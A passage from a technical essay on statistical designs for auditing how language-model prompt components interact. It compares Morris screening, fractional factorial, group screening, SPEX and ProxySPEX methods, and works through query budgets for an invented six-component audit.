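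### One effect measured in many set-ups

Morris's method measures how much an effect varies between backgrounds. Social scientists do something similar with a specification curve, which shows a result under every reasonable choice of method. *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* (Crainic, Yee and Koh) applied this approach to language models playing survey respondents. The study varied the model, persona, question framing, system prompt style, temperature and number of examples. This gave 2,592 cells, with 600 specifications, for three questions from a 2024 survey of American voters.

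The difference between simulated supporters of the two parties is like an elementary effect of the persona, with each specification serving as a background. It had the same sign in 95% of specifications for two questions and 83% for the third. An effect that changes sign in up to one background in six would look like an interaction on a Morris plot, though randomness in the answers could cause some of the reversals when the difference is small.

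For each choice, the researchers also calculated η², the share of variance that the choice explains by itself. On gun control, framing explained 16.0% and the model 6.5%, but the model explained the most on the other two questions. Like a first-order Sobol' index, η² leaves out interactions, so a choice with a low value is not necessarily negligible.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) reports wider variation for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a later estimate toward it. Across 2,430 configurations of models, prompts and questions, the effect ranged from reversed to stronger than is typical in humans. This spread includes differences between models and questions, so it doesn't measure how much prompt components interact.

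### Interactions among the words of a question

Interactions can also involve the question itself. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 50 open-weight models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Their inputs were the words of the question and its options, each visible or masked. They used the log-odds of the correct answer as the output and estimated an interaction for every set of words. For two words, their basic formula is the mixed difference with the other words masked. They repeated the calculation with five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators.

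The score measures how much each important interaction changes from one template to another, relative to its average size across the two, and averages this over all the important interactions. It is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every interaction reverses sign. The models scored between 1.268 and 1.752. For an interaction that keeps its sign, a score of 1.268 means it is about 4.5 times as large with one template as with the other. When the model's answer changed between templates, about half of the important interactions had reversed sign. Many were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

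Interactions among many words were the least stable. Larger models, fine-tuned models and prompts with examples all had lower scores, but mainly because interactions among few words became more stable. Interactions among many words are less stable partly because they combine more outputs. An interaction among k words adds and subtracts 2^k outputs. If a new template shifts each output by an independent amount, the standard deviation of the change in the interaction is twice that of a single shift for two words and 16 times for eight.

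These inputs are smaller than the components an auditor would normally test, and masking words often leaves a question that no user would send. The result is still relevant to prompt audits because even changing capitalization can alter how other parts of a prompt combine. In the same study, a small share of the interactions reproduced the model's output closely, and the sparse methods in the next section rely on this assumption.

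### Random answers and stronger models

Most of these experiments avoid random answers by reading probabilities from open-weight models or setting the temperature to zero. An auditor of a deployed model often can't read the probabilities, and setting the temperature to zero may change the interactions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) is a rare exception. It measures the political leaning of language models while varying seven discrete factors, including the language, the instructions and the persona, and it separates the randomness of the answers from the effects of the prompt. It then divides these effects into a part that the seven factors explain and a remainder. The remainder would include interactions that the factors' separate contributions miss, but the paper doesn't break it down by pair of factors.

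In the "3+2=" experiment, classification would take many more queries with sampled answers. Ten trajectories that try every text in the slot take 180 runs, or 180 queries if each returns a probability, as in the original experiment. With sampled answers, σ is easiest to estimate when the noise in an elementary effect is about as large as σ. At the minimum values of σ calculated above, reaching that noise level takes about 95 queries per run for Mistral-7B and 22 for GPT-OSS-20B, or roughly 17,000 and 4,000 in total. GPT-OSS-20B needs fewer because its interactions are larger and many of its probabilities are near 0% or 100%, where answers vary less.

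TheVERY closest published experiment to a Morris screen of a prompt is the 21-run screen by Xie and colleagues, which used a different design and a small model at temperature zero. Most of the other experiments also used small or older models, and several of the tasks are trivial for current systems. Stronger models may well have fewer interactions that involve formatting, since GPT 5.4 was largely unaffected by it and the GPT-4.1 models handled combined constraints better than the GPT-4o models did. Substitution between instructions and examples is less likely to disappear, because it was strong in GPT 5.4 and any model that can learn a task from either one will gain little from the other.

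## What other designs could an auditor use on the same budget?

When inputs are prompt components and answers are random, an auditor can usually learn more from the same number of calls by changing many components at once than by changing them one at a time. But each of these designs relies on an assumption that Morris's method doesn't need: that interactions are small, that few of them are large, or that the direction of every effect is known in advance. If the assumption is wrong, the results are often wrong too, and nothing in the data shows it.

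### Four runs for three inputs

A *fractional factorial design* runs a carefully chosen part of all the possible combinations. Suppose the auditor adds a third component, a formatting rule that has no effect at all, to the worked example and the step-by-step instruction of the earlier invented table. Instead of all eight combinations, the auditor runs four:

| Run | Worked example | Instruction | Formatting rule | Pass rate |
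|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | yes | 60% |
| 2 | yes | no | no | 72% |
| 3 | no | yes | no | 70% |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | 62% |

The auditor estimates a main effect by subtracting the average pass rate without the component from the average with it. This gives 67 − 65 = +2 points for the worked example and 66 − 66 = 0 for the instruction, both correct. For the formatting rule it gives 61 − 71 = −10 points, although the rule has no effect.

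The rule is present exactly when the other two components are both present or both absent, so its estimated effect is its main effect plus half the mixed difference of the other two, which is −20/2 = −10. Statisticians call this *aliasing*, and it can also hide a real effect. If the rule added 10 points, runs 1 and 4 would score 70% and 72%, and its estimated effect would be zero.

The auditor cannot detect this problem from the four results, because no two runs differ in only one component, so they contain no elementary effects. The auditor can fix this with a *foldover*, which repeats each prompt with every component switched. Here, the four extra runs complete the eight combinations, and the estimate for the formatting rule becomes zero.

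### Separating effects takes more runs

Statisticians grade regular fractional designs by *resolution*. At resolution III, as in the four-run example, some main effects share an estimate with a pairwise interaction. At resolution IV, no main effect shares an estimate with a pairwise interaction, but some pairwise interactions share estimates with one another. At resolution V, only interactions among three or more inputs can distort the estimates of main effects and pairwise interactions. The smallest regular resolution V design for twenty inputs has 512 runs.

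*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* used a resolution V design to test 16 combinations of five design changes, just enough to calculate one constant, five main effects and ten pairwise interactions. This design cannot separate each main effect from the interaction of the other four changes, or each pairwise interaction from the interaction of the other three. It also leaves no extra combinations to check that these higher-order interactions are small.

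*Plackett–Burman designs*, which date from 1946, use fewer runs. The number of runs must be a multiple of four and larger than the number of inputs, so 24 runs are enough for twenty inputs. *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications* (2026) says they are usually used as a quick first stage to pick the key inputs from a large pool.

The mixing in these designs is harder to trace. Woods and Lewis explain that in the 12-run version for eleven inputs, each main effect is partly mixed with the 45 pairwise interactions that don't involve that input. Each interaction enters nine main effects at a third of its strength. The −20-point mixed difference for the worked example and the instruction would shift nine other estimates up or down by 3.3 points each. Many small interactions together can cause similar errors. If every pair had a mixed difference of 4 points with a random sign,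 a typical main effect would be wrong by about 4.5 points.

An advantage of partial mixing is that no interaction follows exactly the same pattern as a main effect, so a regression can sometimes separate the two when only a few effects are large.

All these designs resist noise better than Morris trajectories because every run contributes to every main effect, whereas each elementary effect in a trajectory uses only two runs. For d inputs and the same number of calls, the noise variance of an estimated average effect is (d + 1)/2 times as large with trajectories as with a balanced factorial design, or 10.5 times as large for twenty inputs. With twenty inputs, 10,500 calls and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error of each main effect due to noise is 1.0 percentage points with the factorial design and 3.2 with trajectories.

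Factorial designs can also account for prompt length, which changes whenever the auditor adds or removes text. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) compares designs on a DeepSeek model, with eight answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. The experiment varies verbosity and the precision of the role description as separate factors, so they don't distort the two role-design effects of interest. Its output is a proof's score minus one point per thousand tokens, so a prompt that raises the score slightly but uses many tokens can rank below a shorter one.

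### Fewer runs than inputs

A *supersaturated* design has too few runs to estimate every main effect, even without noise. Woods and Lewis give examples with 10 inputs in 6 runs and 21 inputs in 12 runs. Main effects are mixed with one another as well as with interactions, so the results are useful only if few inputs are active and their effects are large.

*Group screening* saves runs by switching several inputs together and looking inside a group only if it has an effect. It grew out of a method for testing pooled blood samples, where one negative result clears everyone in the pool. *Sequential bifurcation* applies the idea repeatedly:

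1. The auditor runs the prompt with every component off, then with every component on. If the outputs differ by less than a threshold, the search ends.
2. Otherwise, the auditor splits the components into two groups and runs the prompt with only the first group on. Comparing this run with the all-off run gives the effect of the first group, and comparing it with the all-on run gives the effect of the second.
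3. The auditor keeps splitting every group whose effect exceeds the threshold until only single components remain.

If only one of sixteen components matters, this takes six runs. But if opposite effects cancel within a group, the auditor wrongly discards the group, so each component's "on" setting must be the one that raises the output.

Interactions cause the same error even when the direction of each input's effect seems clear. In the invented table, the worked example and the instruction each help when added alone, but the pass rate is 60% with neither and 62% with both. With a threshold of 3 points, the search ends after two runs and the auditor discards both inputs. Adding mirrored runs removes pairwise interactions from the group effects. Woods and Lewis point out that if the searches with and without these runs select different inputs, interactions are present.

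An auditor could also use an *iterated fractional factorial design*, which randomly regroups the inputs several times and keeps only those whose group is active every time. The design can also reverse "on" and "off" at random, so that effects within a group are less likely to cancel out repeatedly. Woods and Lewis say it takes more runs than other group methods but can work for thousands of inputs if very few are active.

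### How the designs did on known functions

Woods and Lewis tested six methods on the two twenty-input functions mentioned earlier. One function has six active inputs, most of them weak, and the other, Morris's function, has ten. The table shows how many active inputs some of the methods found.

| Design | Runs | Weak-effects function (6 active) | Morris's function (10 active) |
|---|---|---|---|
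| Supersaturated | 16 | 3, and 2 false alarms | 6, and 9 false alarms |
| Definitive screening | 41 | 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian process, stepwise | 41 | 6 | 4 |
| Systematic fractional replicate | 42 | 5 | 6 |
| Morris | 42 | 3 | 8 |
| Gaussian process, stepwise | 84 | 6 | 10 |
| Morris | 84 | 5 | 10 |

A *definitive screening design* tests each input at three settings, including a middle one, so it can't be used without modification for components that are either present or absent. The Gaussian process method fits a flexible statistical surrogate to runs spread over the input space. It beat Morris's method on weak effects, but at 41 runs it found only half as many inputs of Morris's function.

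The *systematic fractional replicate* combines the two one-at-a-time plans from the first section. The auditor runs the empty prompt, each component alone, the full prompt, and the full prompt with each component removed in turn, which takes 2d + 2 runs. This gives each input one elementary effect near the empty prompt and one near the full prompt. In the worked example these are +12 and −8, and the difference between them reveals the interaction that each plan misses by itself. With a lower cut-off than the table's, this design found every active input of both functions without false alarms.

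The design's weakness is that it tests only two backgrounds. When Woods and Lewis changed the coefficients of Morris's function so that main effects and three-way interactions cancelled at both backgrounds, the design missed four active inputs even with the lower cut-off, while Morris's method did as well as before.

In a comparison of six screening methods on two functions, Morris's method was the most effective and robust, and effective screening took at least 40 runs. Both functions are deterministic and have curved effects, which favours Morris's method over designs made for linear models. The ranking may be different for prompts, because a component that is either present or absent can't have a curved effect, and random answers favour designs in which every run contributes to every estimate.

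### A 21-run screen of fifteen prompt components

Xie and colleagues included exactly three of fifteen possible components in each prompt, because long prompts with many instructions tend to confuse a model. The components included a role, a worked example, and instructions to think step by step, to define variables and set up equations, to arrange the information in a table, and to check the answer. Each screen used 21 of the 455 possible combinations.

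In each run, Llama 3.1 8B answered the same 200 problems from the GSM8K collection. The researchers chose the 21 prompts in ten ways and ran a full screen for each. Some methods balanced how often each component and each pair of components appeared, one spread the prompts as far apart as possible, and one chose them at random. The researchers dropped one method because its regression selected no components, and compared the other nine.

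For each screen, they fitted both the main effects of all fifteen components and a penalised regression. Three of the designs used pilot results to set the balance between components and pairs. All three identified the equations and the table as harmful, and two suggested that thinking step by step and solving each part of a problem separately might help.

The researchers then tested these conclusions on new problems. For each design, they built one prompt from the three components with the highest estimated effects and another from the three with the lowest. On ten samples of 100 problems, they compared both with the bare prompt, which scored about 83%.

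For eight of the nine designs, the supposedly harmful prompt lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points. Even with 21 randomly chosen prompts, the loss was 6.7 points. The harmful components were easy to find, and the choice of design hardly mattered.

The helpful components were much harder to confirm. The largest gain was 1.8 points with a standard error of 1.6, and it came from a design in which the full regression had found no significant component. The random design tied for second place with a gain of 1.1 points. If none of the nine prompts had any effect, the largest of nine independent estimates would typically be about 1.5 standard errors above zero, and this one is only 1.1. Xie and colleagues see a narrow advantage for their tuned designs and suggest that a model that already scores 83% has little room to improve. But these results are also what one would expect if no prompt helped.

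Because every run contains exactly three components, removing one means adding another, so the screen contains no elementary effects. When all components appear equally often, the fitted effects add up to zero, so each one compares a component with the average of the fifteen, not with leaving it out. If most components do some harm, one with a positive estimate may still lower accuracy. Including the bare prompt as a 22nd run would let the auditor measure each effect against leaving the component out, provided the effects are additive.

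The experiment can't show whether they are. The 21 prompts contain 63 pairs in total, and fifteen components form 105, so at least 42 pairs never appear together. The main effects explained between 74% and 95% of the variance in each screen, which sounds nearly additive. But fifteen coefficients fitted to 21 runs would explain about 70% on average even if the scores were pure noise. (The paper's significance tests are described as having ten degrees of freedom, but 21 runs minus 15 coefficients leaves six.)

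Morris's method would not have solved this problem with 21 runs, because estimating σ takes at least two trajectories, and each trajectory through fifteen components takes 16 runs. The ten screens together took 210 runs, enough for thirteen trajectories, but those would have included prompts with far more than three components. An auditor who must keep every prompt at three components could instead swap one component for another while varying the other two, which shows whether the difference between the swapped components depends on the rest of the prompt.

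The results are also a reason to avoid sequential bifurcation for prompts. Xie and colleagues cite earlier research in which equations and tables helped models reason, so an auditor who set the directions of their effects from that research would have got both wrong.

### Random settings and a regression

To find interactions among twenty components, an auditor can draw a new random setting of all of them for every call. Each component is present half the time, independently of the others. For any pair, the average mixed difference over all backgrounds is then

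D = 2 × (pass rate when both or neither are present − pass rate when exactly one is present)

For the worked example and the instruction, this is 2 × (61 − 71) = −20. Every call contributes to the estimates for all 190 pairs. With 10,500 calls and a pass rate near 50%, each D has a standard error of about 2 points. After correction for 190 tests, an estimate would need to exceed about 7 points to be significant. The auditor could therefore reliably identify pairs with interactions of 10 points or more.

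The same calls can classify inputs. If no interaction involves more than two components and backgrounds are uniform, the ±1 expansion gives

σ² = ¼ × (the sum of D² over all pairs that contain the input)

Noise inflates each squared estimate, so the auditor subtracts the squared standard error first. If an input has a σ of 10 points spread evenly over its 19 pairs, each D is only 4.6 points. That is too small to identify which pairs interact, but the standard error of the estimated σ² is about 20% of the true σ². The best trajectory plan compared earlier had an error of 94% with the same number of calls.

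This is a large advantage, but it depends on leaving out interactions among three or more components. If those exist, σ comes out too small, and an interacting input can look additive. With trajectories, σ includes interactions among any number of components, though it may miss rare ones. Results from random settings also apply only to prompts with about half the components present. An auditor could make most calls at random settings and use a few trajectories, with many calls per run, to check for effects that the pairwise formula fails to predict.

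### Hundreds of inputs: SPEX and ProxySPEX

The regression becomes impractical when every sentence or word of a long prompt is an input. A hundred inputs form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million sets of five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for the few large interactions without listing all the candidates. It masks parts of one prompt, records how strongly the model still favours its original answer or a chosen class, and estimates the coefficients of the ±1 expansion.

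SPEX uses aliasing deliberately. In the four-run example, one estimate combined the formatting rule's effect with the interaction of the other two components. If the auditor repeats the four runs with the worked example switched in each, every coefficient involving it changes sign, so the combined estimate changes from −10 to +10. Switching the instruction also reverses the estimate, but switching the formatting rule does not. The large coefficient is therefore the interaction between the worked example and the instruction.

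With only three inputs, this saves nothing, but the same idea works for hundreds:

1. SPEX chooses masks that gather all the coefficients into a limited number of sums. If few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one of them.
2. It repeats the masks with certain groups of inputs switched. The pattern of sign changes identifies the inputs in each large coefficient. An error-correcting code, of the kind used to repair garbled messages, keeps the number of repeats small and tolerates some wrong signs.
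3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found from the other sums, which often isolates new ones, and continues until it finds no more.

The number of masked prompts grows slowly with the number of inputs but quickly with the number of sums. The three settings that Kang and colleagues tested take 1,344, 5,376 and 21,504 prompts for 12 to 36 inputs, and 1,968, 7,872 and 31,488 prompts for 93 to 215 inputs.

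Accuracy is the share of variance (R²) that the recovered coefficients explained on new, randomly masked prompts. A small sentiment classifier classified the film reviews, and Llama 3.2 3B answered the questions in HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The table gives results for the largest setting.

| Prompts | Inputs | Best additive method | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
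| Film reviews | 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 |

Additive methods did worst on the short HotpotQA prompts, where an answer may need two or three sentences at once. For 16 to 31 inputs, a regression on every pair and triple did slightly better than SPEX, scoring 0.98 on the reviews and 0.72 on HotpotQA, where SPEX scored 0.67. Kang and colleagues note that listing the interactions is feasible when there are few inputs, so an auditor with twenty components has little reason to use SPEX.

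Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) estimate that SPEX needs roughly 20,000 queries for 100 inputs. Their method, ProxySPEX, needs about a tenth as many. It masks inputs at random and trains gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, to predict the model's output. It then calculates the coefficients of the ±1 expansion directly from the trees, without further queries, and keeps the largest. In two of their tasks, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

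The ProxySPEX paper tested budgets of 2 to 8 times n log₂ n queries for n inputs. That would be 173 to 691 queries for 20 inputs, although the paper's prompts had at least 60 inputs. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX reproduced the outputs about 15% to 25% more accurately than an additive regression.

The method saves queries by making a second assumption, that large interactions contain smaller ones that also matter. If words A, B and C interact strongly, then the pairs AB, AC and BC should usually be among the strongest terms too. Butler and colleagues found that more than 80% of such subsets were among the strongest terms in samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. In simulations without this hierarchy, the trees did poorly. They could have trouble finding the interaction between the worked example and the instruction among twenty components, because the instruction has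 no main effect that would lead a tree to split on it first.

Both methods also assume *sparsity*, meaning that only a few interactions are large. In Qin and colleagues' study of word interactions, 3% to 5% of the interactions were enough to nearly reproduce a model's outputs. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) derives sparsity from several conditions, including that very large sets of inputs don't interact and that the output doesn't fall too sharply as more inputs are hidden. Its tests on several language models also found few strong interactions.

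Effects may be less sparse among prompt components than among words. In the "3+2=" experiment, forward selection kept 19 to 21 of the 45 possible pairs of worked examples. An auditor can check sparsity by predicting the output of random prompts held back from the fit. A low R² means the method has missed something, unless noise is the cause.

It is harder to check whether a method has identified the right interacting inputs than whether it predicts outputs correctly. SPEX often selected the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for a HotpotQA answer. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations are a flat list, which doesn't show how the marked items combine. They can confirm that SPEX found relevant text, but not that it found the right interaction.

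If the auditor only wants to find the most important inputs, modelling interactions may not be worth the extra queries. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for the attention heads inside a model that matter most for mathematics. Its additive method did about as well with 300 evaluations as ProxySPEX, which models interactions, did with 500. The original ProxySPEX experiment used 5,000 evaluations, so this comparison tested it on a small budget.

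SPEX and ProxySPEX have been tested little on pass/fail answers. Their main experiments used numerical scores from the model, which contain little noise. Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to a closed model, GPT-4o mini, but the provider supplied the probability of each answer. If a provider returns only text, the auditor would need more queries, but it is unclear how many.

### The designs side by side

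For a deterministic model with numeric inputs, Morris's method is the safest first choice. If the inputs are twenty components that can each be present or absent, and the model's answers vary between identical calls, testing random combinations and fitting a regression is better, as long as interactions among three or more components are small. With fewer than about 40 runs, an auditor can realistically look only for large main effects. The run counts below are for twenty inputs and don't include repeated calls.

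| Design | Runs | Main assumptions | Detects interactions? | Names pairs? | Tolerance of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | 21 | No interactions | No | No | Low |
| Morris, ten trajectories | 210 | Sampled backgrounds are varied enough | Yes, but not separately from curvature | No | Low |
| Clustered, one square per pair | 211 per copy | Same as Morris | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Systematic fractional replicate | 42 | Effects at the two extremes are typical | Yes, if they show there | No | Low |
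| Plackett–Burman | 24 | Interactions are small | Only if few are large | Sometimes | High |
| Resolution V factorial | 512 | No interactions among three or more inputs | Yes | Yes | High |
| Supersaturated | 16 in the test above | Few active inputs, all with large effects | Rarely | Rarely | Low |
| Sequential bifurcation | 2 to 21 | Known directions, no interactions | Only with mirrored runs | No | Moderate, with repeated runs |
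| Random settings and regression | Hundreds to thousands | Interactions involve few inputs | Yes | Yes, if large | High |
| SPEX | 1,344 to 21,504 | Few large interactions | Yes | Yes | Little tested on pass/fail answers |
| ProxySPEX | 173 to 691 by its budget rule | Few large interactions, with important subsets | Yes | Yes | Little tested on pass/fail answers |

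## How many queries would a complete prompt audit need?

An audit of six prompt components using Morris trajectories needs about 16,000 calls to have a good chance of finding an interaction of 15 percentage points. A screen a quarter of that size would still find the largest average effects but would usually miss the interaction. The audit below is invented, so we know the right answers and can calculate how often each step would find them.

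### An invented audit of six components

Suppose a prompt has six components, each present (1) or absent (0), and the model's true pass rate in percent is

f = 50 + 10x₁ − 20x₂ + 15x₃x₄

Components 5 and 6 do nothing. Component 3 adds 15 points if component 4 is present and nothing otherwise. All combinations have equal weight, so component 4 is present in half the backgrounds. The effect of component 3 therefore has a mean and standard deviation of 7.5 points, as does the effect of component 4.

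The auditor runs 20 trajectories of seven runs each and makes 100 calls per run, each with a new, randomly chosen question, for a total of 14,000 calls. Near a 50% pass rate, one call has a variance of 0.25, so the noise variance of an elementary effect is 2 × 0.25/100 = 0.005. Noise alone gives every effect a standard deviation of 0.071, or 7.1 percentage points.

| Component | True μ | True σ | Typical measured σ, 100 calls per run | Typical measured σ, 25 calls per run |
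|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 2 | −20 | 0 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10.3 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10.3 | 16.0 |
| 5 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 7.1 | 14.1 |

The average effects of components 1 and 2 are easy to detect. Over 20 trajectories, noise gives μ a standard error of 7.1/√20 = 1.6 points, so μ is about six standard errors from zero for component 1 and more than twelve for component 2.

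To detect the interaction, the auditor must show that component 3's effects vary more than noise alone would explain. For a component without interactions, 19 times the ratio of measured variance to noise variance follows a chi-squared distribution with 19 degrees of freedom. Palomar College's *Critical Values for Chi-Square* gives the 5% limit as 30.144. The auditor therefore flags a component if its measured variance exceeds 0.005 × 30.144/19 = 0.0079, or a σ of 8.9 points. Component 3's expected variance is 0.0106, which is 2.125 times the noise variance, so the test detects its interaction whenever a chi-squared variable with 19 degrees of freedom exceeds 30.144/2.125 = 14.2, which happens 77% of the time.

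With 25 calls per run, the screen takes 3,500 calls and the noise variance is four times as large. Component 1 is still about three standard errors from zero. But the expected variance of component 3's effects is only 1.28 times the noise variance, and the chance of detecting its interaction falls to 21%.

These figures assume that the noise variance is known and that the measured effects are normally distributed. JMP's documentation page *Power for One Sample Variance* makes the same normality assumption. But component 3's true effects take only two values, 0 and 15. Allowing for this raises its chance of detection to about 82% with 100 calls per run, but leaves it at 21% with 25 calls. The true pass rates range from 30% to 75%, so the average variance per call is 0.233, slightly below the 0.25 used here.

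An auditor who wants a 90% chance of detection should add trajectories rather than more calls per run. The current 100 calls per run is already close to the best number for estimating this σ, which is 89 by the rule 2s²/σ² from the section on random answers. By the original approximation, 31 trajectories are enough, for a total of 21,700 calls.

If interactions among three or more components are small, the random-settings design from the previous section would need far fewer calls. With 3,500 calls, it would estimate the average mixed difference of components 3 and 4 with a standard error of 3.4 points. The interaction would be significant 93% of the time after a correction for testing all 15 pairs.

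### The pilot and the cut-offs

The variance test needs an accurate estimate of the noise variance. If the auditor underestimates it by 25%, the chance of flagging an inert component rises from 5% to 25%. Overestimating it by 25% lowers the chance of detecting component 3's interaction from 77% to 54%.

Errors of this size are realistic after a small pilot. Messing advises treating projections from pilots as accurate only to within 20% to 30%. A pilot can therefore help the auditor choose the number of calls, but the final test should use noise estimates from the main experiment. Here, the pass rate of each of the 140 runs provides such an estimate. If all runs shared the same questions, the auditor would instead have to repeat some calls in the main experiment to estimate the noise.

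The invented audit starts with a pilot of 400 calls, in which the auditor asks 50 questions twice with each of four prompts. The pilot also shows whether the model refuses some questions or gives answers that the grader can't read. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends starting with small runs and using a power analysis to choose the number of test questions. The guidance covers automated tests of what models can do, but both steps apply equally to a screen.

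Before the main experiment, the auditor sets the cut-offs by simulating an inert component, which requires no queries to the model. Each simulation generates 20 pairs of runs with identical pass rates and calculates σ over them. When this is repeated thousands of times, about 5% of the σ values will exceed 8.9 points, the cut-off above. Woods and Lewis describe a similar method for statistical surrogates, which adds an artificial inert input to the data and judges the real inputs against it.

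The auditor could also include a real dummy step in each trajectory by running the same prompt twice in a row, which adds 20 runs, or 2,000 calls. This can reveal problems that a simulation can't: if the dummy's σ is far above 7.1 points, the model or the server may be changing between runs. However, a single dummy is a poor basis for a cut-off, because its own σ is uncertain. If the auditor compared component 3's variance only with the dummy's, the chance of detecting the interaction would be about 48%.

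The auditor also has to decide how large an effect must be to matter. This audit sets the threshold at an average effect of 5 points or a σ of 7.5 points, the σ that a single pairwise interaction of 15 points produces. The auditor should record these thresholds before making the main calls. The network's guidance goes further and describes writing and approving a draft report before testing begins.

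An auditor can also test the whole plan by inventing several plausible sets of effects, simulating the audit many times, and counting how often it misses active components or flags inactive ones. Xie and colleagues used simulation to tune their prompt design before collecting the main results.

### Leaving some components undecided

A component that fails the variance test isn't necessarily additive, because noise may have hidden its interaction. The auditor needs a second, lower cut-off. A component counts as free of interactions only if its measured σ is so low that a component with a true σ of 7.5 points would score that low just 5% of the time. With 100 calls per run, this cut-off also happens to be 7.5 points, and components with a measured σ between 7.5 and 8.9 points are *undecided*. With 25 calls per run, the two cut-offs are 11.7 and 17.8 points.

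| Components | Calls per run | Interacting | Undecided | No interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 100 | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| 1, 2, 5 and 6 | 100 | 5% | 26% | 69% |
| 3 and 4 | 25 | 21% | 74% | 5% |
| 1, 2, 5 and 6 | 25 | 5% | 79% | 16% |

The smaller screen leaves about three quarters of the components undecided. Without the undecided class, an auditor would call component 3 additive in most of these audits.

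Showing that an average effect is negligible also takes positive evidence. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* reverses the usual test by assuming that an effect is large enough to matter until the data show otherwise. With a limit of 5 points and a 5% error rate, an auditor using the larger screen can call component 5's average effect negligible if the estimate is within 2.4 points of zero, which happens 87% of the time. In the smaller screen, the margin of error is 5.2 points, which exceeds the limit, so no result could show that the effect is negligible.

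An auditor can keep sampling an undecided component, as Shi and Chen do. They tested their procedure on Morris's twenty-input function, starting with 20 elementary effects per input. Thirteen inputs needed no more. For each of the six inputs with the strongest interactions, it took an average of between 133 and 189 elementary effects to decide whether the average effect was significant. An auditor with a fixed budget will often have to stop earlier and report some components as undecided.

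Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first significant one makes false alarms more common, because the chi-squared test assumes the results are checked only once. *Design-Driven Inference* avoids this by calculating a score for each batch of calls and multiplying the scores. If the effect is large enough to matter, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every batch and declare the effect negligible once the product reaches 20.

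### Correcting for twelve tests

Testing both μ and σ for each of six components takes twelve tests. In six of these, there is no effect to detect: the σ tests of components 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the μ tests of components 5 and 6. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, about 26% of audits will have at least one false alarm.

Shi and Chen divide the allowed error rate among all the tests, here about 0.4% each. This lowers the chance of detecting component 3's interaction from 77% to 49%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 40 trajectories, or 28,000 calls. Controlling the false discovery rate, as in *An Efficient Morris Method-Based Framework for Simulation Factor Screening*, is less strict.

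It takes fewer calls to keep the 5% limit for the screen and test any interaction it suggests on new calls, which should expose most false alarms. The lenient screen can also detect the interaction through either component 3 or component 4, and it flags at least one of them in about 95% of audits. If it flags only one, the auditor knows that a partner is missing.

### Confirming the interaction

Suppose the 14,000 calls give these results, also invented:

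| Component | Measured μ | Measured σ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 6.4 | Additive |
| 2 | −18.9 | 7.2 | Additive |
| 3 | 8.8 | 10.9 | Interacting |
| 4 | 5.4 | 8.6 | Undecided |
| 5 | 1.3 | 7.0 | Negligible |
| 6 | −1.9 | 6.8 | Negligible |

The auditor was somewhat lucky, since on average one of the four components without interactions would also be undecided. Component 4 is the obvious candidate for the one that interacts with component 3.

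To check, the auditor tests all four combinations of components 3 and 4, making 400 new calls for each. Every call uses a new question and a random setting of the other four components, so the result is an average over the same reference distribution. The standard error of the mixed difference is √(4 × 0.25/400) = 0.05, or 5 points. The true value of 15 points is three standard errors from zero, so a test at the 5% level detects it 85% of the time.

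| | Without component 4 | With component 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Without component 3** | 44% | 45% |
| **With component 3** | 47% | 61% |

In these invented results, the mixed difference is 61 − 47 − 45 + 44 = 13 points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 23. This confirms the interaction but leaves its size uncertain.

If a third component were in doubt, the auditor could test all eight combinations of the three with 200 calls each. This would also take 1,600 calls and would estimate each of the three average mixed differences with the same standard error of 5 points, but the auditor would have to correct for three tests.

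The new calls matter because noise that exaggerates a component's interactions also makes the component more likely to be flagged. In the audits that flag component 3, the noise-corrected estimate of its σ is typically about 8.3 points with 100 calls per run and 13.3 points with 25, compared with a true value of 7.5. The network's guidance lists using the same data to adjust a test and to produce its final results among the "most common and consequential mistakes" in measuring what models can do.

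The pilot, screen and confirmation take 400 + 14,000 + 1,600 = 16,000 calls, or about $16 at a dollar per thousand. With twenty components instead of six, each trajectory would have 21 runs and the screen alone would take 42,000 calls.

### What the report should state

NIST, the US standards agency, warns that common ways of reporting AI benchmark results may rely on unstated assumptions, mix up different meanings of performance, or fail to quantify uncertainty properly. A screening audit can have all three problems, so its report should state the reference distribution, the output scale, the model version and the smallest effect the audit could have detected.

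The reference distribution can change a component's class. If 90% of the company's real prompts contained component 4, component 3 would have a μ of 13.5 points and a σ of 4.5. The 14,000-call screen would then flag component 3 as interacting about 31% of the time instead of 77%, even though the model is the same.

The output scale matters because components can be additive in percentage points but interact in log-odds, or the reverse. The report should also say how the answers were graded, because using stronger models as graders doesn't guarantee agreement. When Messing used three leading closed models to judge whether responses were safe, their disagreements about particular responses accounted for 60.6% of the variance, compared with 23.8% for his original judges, a mix of stronger and weaker models.

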